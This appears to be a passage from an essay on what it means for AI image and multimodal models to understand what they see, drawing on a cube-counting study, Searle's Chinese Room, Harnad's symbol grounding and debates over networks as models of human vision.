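Part of the difficulty came from the third dimension. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, counted every colour correctly for 3.0% of the objects. When the researchers laid out the same cubes as separate flat tiles, it got 52.4% right, and most of its remaining mistakes came from confusing gold and yellow. Models also overcounted the cubes of a colour much more often than they undercounted them. They may have double-counted cubes visible in both views, although the researchers didn't test this.

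The information had reached the language model. The researchers trained a probe on 800 other objects, using the numbers that Qwen3.5-27B's image network passes to its language model. The probe recovered all the colour counts for 65.0% of the test objects. Training on labelled examples gave the probe an advantage, but it couldn't have recovered the counts if those numbers didn't contain them. On the definition that looks at internal states, the model represented the content but didn't use it in its answers, much as with CLIP and the apple.

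The researchers also removed the pictures. Three models answered "3" to every question about the number of visible floors in an object, which was right 43% of the time, and "0" to every question about connected colours, which was right 51% of the time. In another control, the question about the total number of cubes had five options, and the right one was always in the middle. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on this version without pictures by always choosing the third option. The low scores on colour counts are hard to inflate this way, because repeating one answer would score only 1%.

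Knowledge of structure can't mean complete knowledge, since fewer than a quarter of the people could fully describe how two objects differed. It also has to be about the scene in the picture. The text-only model may have learned from text that the heart lies between the lungs, but it has no information about where this patient's heart is. The people who saw the red patch still knew a great deal about the room, the apparatus and the position of the patch. CLIP would need to represent the paper as stuck to the apple and the word as written on the paper. Its difficulty matching properties to objects suggests that its answers don't use such relations reliably. A class name such as "gibbon" provides no evidence either way about whether the panda classifier represents structure. Cubes that never move provide no evidence about likely events.

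### A link to the world

Under all of these definitions, experiments can settle whether a system understands. Searle argued that no such experiment could be enough to show that a computer running a program understands. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, based only on their shapes. People outside send in stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding, because a computer does nothing more than he does in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they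 are made of.

Searle also argued that giving a computer a camera would not make it understand what it sees. He imagined himself inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Some of the symbols he handled would come from the camera, but he wouldn't know that, and to him they would just be more symbols. The same argument applies to multimodal models, in which the picture reaches the language model in the same format as words.

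Defenders of machine understanding often answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. This reply works only if the man must understand whatever the system understands, which Searle's opponents deny. Searle thought that they, in turn, were assuming what they needed to prove, and neither side has an experiment to settle the question.

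In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) accepted the argument against pure symbol systems but proposed a solution. He compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Similarly, the text-only X-ray model can connect the name of a lung disease only with other words.

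Harnad suggested tying basic words to sensory input, so that words are not all defined only by other words. Telling two horses apart requires a copy of the shapes they cast on the retina. Calling something a horse requires more, because horses cast endless shapes and some resemble those of mules. The system has to find features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, and the word "horse" then names whatever has those features. Other words can then be defined using these basic ones. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the features.

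This describes an image classifier surprisingly well. By Harnad's standard, CLIP and the panda classifier have at least part of what they need, but they aren't reliable enough. A faint speckle can make the panda classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, and a handwritten word can make CLIP mistake an apple for an iPod. Much the same experiments as before can therefore test part of the link to the world.

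Searle's own version gets both clear cases right, since under it the person understands and the text-only model doesn't. But the verdict is the same for every program, whatever its answers or internal states, so a benchmark score can't be evidence for or against understanding. Searle thought that a machine could understand only if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He left open which materials might have those powers, just as it is an open question whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He didn't say how to detect them in something that isn't an animal, so the only way to apply his requirement to a new kind of machine is to point out that it runs a program.

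The table sets out the verdicts. "Yes" means that the definition would credit the system or person with understanding.

| Definition | CLIP, labelled apple | Classifier, perturbed panda | Text-only X-ray model | Person, green disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably right answers | Yes, on ordinary photographs | Yes, on ordinary photographs | Yes | Yes, in ordinary scenes |
| Answers follow the content | Not if labels count | Not if computed changes count | No | Yes, for ordinary changes |
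| Internal states produce the answer | Half: present but overruled | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Knowledge of structure | Probably not | No evidence | No | Yes, though incomplete |
| Link to the world (Searle) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Link to the world (Harnad) | In part | In part | No | Yes |

Only the first definition fails outright, because it counts the text-only model as understanding images. The definitions based on content, internal states and structure all classify the two clear cases correctly once someone specifies the range of changes or the amount of knowledge they require. They are also more useful than Searle's for judging what a score shows, because they leave the disputed cases to experiment, though this does not refute Searle.

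### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer doubt that the question has a single answer. They describe human understanding as needing little data and relying on compact models with clear causes, whereas large networks rely on enormous numbers of statistical correlations. They ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations "spurious" if they one day gave a machine abilities equal to a person's. They suggest that such a machine might have a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Their example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people could. They recommend studying different kinds of understanding and the problems each is suited to.

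In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

*Understanding Understanding* points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor offer a way to evaluate it. This is a serious gap because, without a minimum that every kind of understanding must meet, one could say that the text-only model has a new, nonhuman understanding of X-rays. Requiring answers to depend on the image's content would rule that out but still allow a network to use features that no person notices.

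### Networks as models of human vision

The dispute Bowers and colleagues started was about a narrower claim, that deep networks are the best available models of human vision. Supporters cite benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict brain recordings and people's behaviour. Bowers and colleagues object that Brain-Score averages over all the images. One study it draws on showed objects both as photographs and as line drawings to test how much shape matters, and the averaging loses that comparison. A network can therefore predict well without working like the brain, just as a digital clock can perfectly predict the time shown on a mechanical clock despite having a different mechanism.

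In controlled experiments the networks mostly didn't behave like people. For example, people find it harder to tell which way two short vertical lines are offset when a square surrounds them. Adding more squares beside the first makes the task easier again, apparently because people group the squares together and see the lines as separate. Standard networks don't show this improvement.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that such differences between networks and people exist but call them a snapshot in time. They note that networks once favoured texture, and that some newer ones favour shape about as much as people do. They also complain that traditional models of vision can't take photographs as input, which makes it hard to tell how well those models explain recognition. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value networks as a general framework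 for studying many mental processes together while still attending to individual findings. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, seek to fix these problems by changing what networks learn from and how they learn.

Bowers and colleagues answer that they never proposed giving up on networks, but they call the ability to recognise photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry" for a model of human vision. An older model called JIM recognises only simple line drawings, yet it is sensitive to the relations between parts, as people are. Bowers and colleagues also report that some commentators had noticed more accurate networks doing worse on Brain-Score.

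The snapshot argument has held up in part, since newer networks' errors are closer to people's. But better training data may not be enough for every kind of network. In one experiment that Bowers and colleagues describe, researchers trained a ResNet-50 to favour shape and then froze 49 of its 50 layers. When it learned new objects that it could recognise either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment, it still relied on the other feature, while people relied on shape.

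The dispute matters less to the question of understanding than it seems to. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which matches people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which also matches their errors and uncertainty. Neither is the same as understanding. A bird that sees colours people can't would be a poor model of human vision, but that wouldn't mean it misunderstands what it sees. Bowers and colleagues' experiments are most useful here as severe tests of whether a network's answers depend on the right things.

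### Doing without the word

One could respond by dropping the word "understanding" and listing what a system can do. Searle's critics told him that whether something understands is often a matter of decision rather than fact. Mitchell and Krakauer mention a scholar who thinks that language models are more like libraries, and that "intelligence" and "agency" are the wrong categories for them. A list is also useful in practice, since a hospital needs to know how often a model misses a collapsed lung, and calling the model's reading "understanding" adds nothing to that figure. The cube study also supports listing abilities separately, because the best model's average of 51.5% combines scores that range from 0% to 88%.

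But the same study also shows that a model can count an object's colours correctly and still fail to answer a simple question about those counts from the picture. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 more objects until it could give every colour count correctly for 68.6% of the test objects. They then asked it for the most common colours, which can be read directly off the counts. It was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. Even for the objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, it was right only 40.8% of the time from the pictures, compared with 99.4% from the text.

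A list would include one score for counting colours and another for naming the most common ones, but it wouldn't show that the model fails to use the first ability when the second task requires it. When people say that someone understands a picture, they usually mean that the person can use one ability to help with another, and can use what they have noticed to answer an unexpected question. Researchers could add an entry for each pair of abilities, but thirteen tasks already make 78 pairs. To choose which pairs to test, they would need some idea of how the abilities should fit together, which is much of what the word "understanding" was used to describe.
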